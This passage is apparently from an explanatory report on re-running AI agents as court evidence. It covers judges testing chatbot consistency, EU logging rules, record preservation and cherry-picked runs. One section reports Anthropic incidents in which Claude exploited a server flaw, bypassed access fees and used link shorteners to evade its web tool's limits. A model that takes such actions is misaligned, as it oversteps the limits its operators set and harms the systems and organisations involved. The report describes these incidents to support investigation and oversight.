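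### Three computers in Saratoga County

Two judges have repeated a query themselves to test how much a model's answers vary. Judge Schopf (2024) had to settle the accounts of a family trust in *In re Weber*, a case in a New York Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates. The beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier. The beneficiary's expert witness calculated what the proceeds would have earned in an investment fund and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check the figures.

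The expert could not recall the prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it had reached its answer. Schopf therefore wrote a new prompt, which asked for the value of 250,000 dollars invested in the fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. Three court computers gave three answers:

| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

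The answers are only about 0.3 percent apart, but Schopf held that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of court evidence. The question has one correct answer, so at least two of the three were wrong. The test does not show whether any of them was right, though a calculation from the fund's published returns could have. It also cannot show why the answers differed. According to its own output, Copilot used information it could find as well as its training data, so the cause could have been random token choice, different search results or something else.

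The test also did not reproduce the expert's own query, because nobody had kept the prompt. It showed that Copilot's answers to this kind of question could vary. Schopf had already rejected the expert's calculations for other reasons. The calculations started more than three years before the trust owned the house, and they left out the $485,000 from its eventual sale.

Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Under the *Frye* test, which New York uses, a method must be generally accepted in the relevant field. Schopf contrasted Copilot with DNA software that New York's highest court had allowed after experts explained its formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles.

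The blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* argues that courts don't need a special duty for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet already has to disclose the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the numbers, and the same principle covers chatbot queries. With or without a special duty, an expert who re-runs an agent should keep every prompt.

### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

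In *United States v. Deleon*, the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The trial judge had given a longer sentence after finding that the robber "physically restrained" the cashier. The appeals court upheld the sentence because of earlier rulings. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) thought those rulings were wrong, and used dictionary definitions of the two words to work out the phrase's ordinary meaning.

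Judge Newsom agreed, but also asked ChatGPT and Claude what the phrase ordinarily means. Claude gave a slightly different answer when asked again, which worried Newsom enough to run a small experiment. On 9 August 2024, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, using a new chat each time.

The answers varied in wording and length but had what Newsom called a "common core". All 20 answers from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini did not always use those terms, but its examples, such as holding or tying someone, were also physical. Newsom concluded that some variation was expected and even useful, since ordinary speakers would not all define the phrase in the same words.

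Consistent answers can still be wrong, and 30 answers from three models are a poor substitute for a survey of 30 people. Newsom treated the results, which matched what Rosenbaum had found, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Newsom reported the experiment unusually well, giving the exact question and model versions in his concurrence and printing the answers in an appendix. He notes that he could not set the temperature in the free chatbots, and that Claude's first answer might have affected its second because both were in the same chat. Anthropic and Google have since retired the Claude and Gemini models he used, so outsiders can no longer repeat most of the experiment, but they can still read the answers and judge whether they agree with one another.

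Newsom and Schopf drew nearly opposite conclusions from variation because Newsom asked for a definition, which can be correctly worded in more than one way, while Schopf asked for a total, which has only one correct value. The refund agent's task also has one correct answer, 90 dollars, but if the shop wants to know how often the agent gets it wrong, it needs to measure the variation between re-runs.

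### Anthropic's October report

Companies also have to decide what counts as a cause when they investigate their own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
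- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool

According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as instructed, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This pattern across several incidents does not establish what caused any one of them.

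According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Re-runs with and without those instructions would test this claim directly. In Anthropic's September experiments, a reminder about the permitted systems often stopped Mythos 5, which makes the claim plausible, but those experiments involved hacking exercises rather than ordinary web tasks.

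Outsiders would struggle to run this test because Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Anthropic did publish the full record of the run in the most serious of the earlier incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program. It also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff.

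Even with the full record, an outsider could not easily repeat the September experiments, because Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. If the released version refused to continue the attack, the safeguards could be the reason.

### What the EU requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan normally would.

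The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, logs must make events traceable to a degree that suits the system's purpose. Companies generally have to keep logs for at least six months.

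A hiring agent's log might therefore show when the agent rejected an applicant and which version of the system was running, but not the model's full inputs and outputs. Such a log could help an investigator find the right run but would not support any of the four kinds of re-run. A company that logs enough for playback does so by choice or because of some other duty. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough if the applicant complains late.

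### What to preserve and who has it

| Procedure | What has to survive | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The task, every model output and tool response in sequence, and the harness with its settings | The shop, or the vendor if it operates the agent |
| Re-execution with recorded tool responses | The same, plus complete model inputs, any encrypted reasoning, sampling settings and access to the same model version | The shop or vendor has the record, and the model company has the model unless its weights are open |
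| Live re-run | The task, the harness, the model and, to recreate the original conditions, copies of files, databases and websites from just before the run | The shop has its own data, and payment companies, couriers and search engines have theirs |
| Counterfactual re-run | Everything needed for whichever of the two live procedures it builds on, plus each edit and the unedited re-runs | The investigator creates and keeps the edits and results |
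| Exact repetition of a model call | The weights, serving software, random-number state and, without a deterministic mode, details of how the server grouped its work | The company that runs the model |

In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright cases brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Asking a company to keep a retired model available for re-runs is a different request and more expensive to meet, and the company that runs the model may not be a party to the case.

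The shop cannot preserve a closed model, but it can ask the model company to keep the relevant version and server logs, and it can run its experiments before access ends. If the shop and the vendor agree on a set of inputs before then, they can collect and store several hundred answers together, so that neither side needs the model to be available at trial.

### How either side could mislead a court

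Both sides could select the runs that suit them, and every run they showed would be genuine. Suppose the agent overpays 10 percent of the time. If the shop runs it 50 times, it has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing at least one overpayment, which it could show to the jury as typical. The vendor could run batches of ten until one contains no overpayments. Each batch has a 35 percent chance of containing none, so the vendor has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one such batch in five.

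OpenAI argued in 2024 that the *New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce its examples of copied articles. Such examples can still prove that a model is able to copy an article, but they don't show how often ordinary users would see a copy.

The other side may have no right to see every re-run. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California protected ChatGPT prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written while preparing the case. The plaintiffs had to hand over the prompts behind the examples in their complaint, but not the prompts whose results they didn't use. Expert witnesses have to disclose more, including the facts and data they considered. A court should therefore give less weight to a few re-runs chosen by a lawyer than to a complete set from an expert.

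Either side can also be selective before the first run. The shop could restart the agent just after the agent wrote that each chair cost 900 dollars, when an overpayment was nearly certain. The vendor could restart it earlier, or use a newer model that makes fewer mistakes.

The vendor might also argue that the overpayment never happened because it could not reproduce it. Suppose the vendor re-runs the agent 20 times, sees 20 correct refunds and claims that someone forged the record. If the agent really overpays 2 percent of the time, 20 correct refunds in a row have a probability of

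0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If the agent never overpays, the probability of this result is 1, which is only about 1.5 times as high as 0.67. That is very weak evidence of forgery, and a matching entry in the payment service's own records would easily outweigh it.

In Anthropic's hacking incidents, the company's research model decided to stop attacking. That decision seldom recurred in re-runs, but the record of the original run shows that it happened.

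Conversely, if the shop reproduces an overpayment, it has shown that the agent can make the mistake, but not that a disputed record is genuine.

### What a fair re-run reports

The two sides should agree on the procedure before anyone sees the results. If they cannot, an investigator can still write it down in advance and give a dated copy to the court or a third party. The final report should include:

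- the complete input, the step at which the re-run started and the exact text of every edit
- the date, the model name in the request and in the response, the settings and the harness version
- every known difference from the original conditions, including substitute models and simulated tools
- the planned number of re-runs and the result of each one, including crashes and runs that left the record
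- the results of unedited re-runs made under the same conditions
- the rule for deciding what counts as an overpayment, who or what applied it, and the raw outputs
- the overpayment rate with its margin of error
- any earlier trials and other edits that the investigator tried

Planning the number of re-runs in advance prevents an investigator from stopping as soon as the results look favourable. The other side can use the raw outputs to check the classification without running the model, which may be the only check left once the model is retired.

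An expert's conclusions should also go no further than the experiment supports. From the earlier experiment with the refund policy, an expert could testify that the wording affects the rate of overpayment. It is harder to show that the wording caused one particular overpayment. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. The experiment's lower limit of 60 percent would meet that standard, but with only 50 re-runs per version, the margin of error reaches down to 31 percent. The expert should therefore not testify from the re-runs alone that the wording probably caused the 900-dollar refund.
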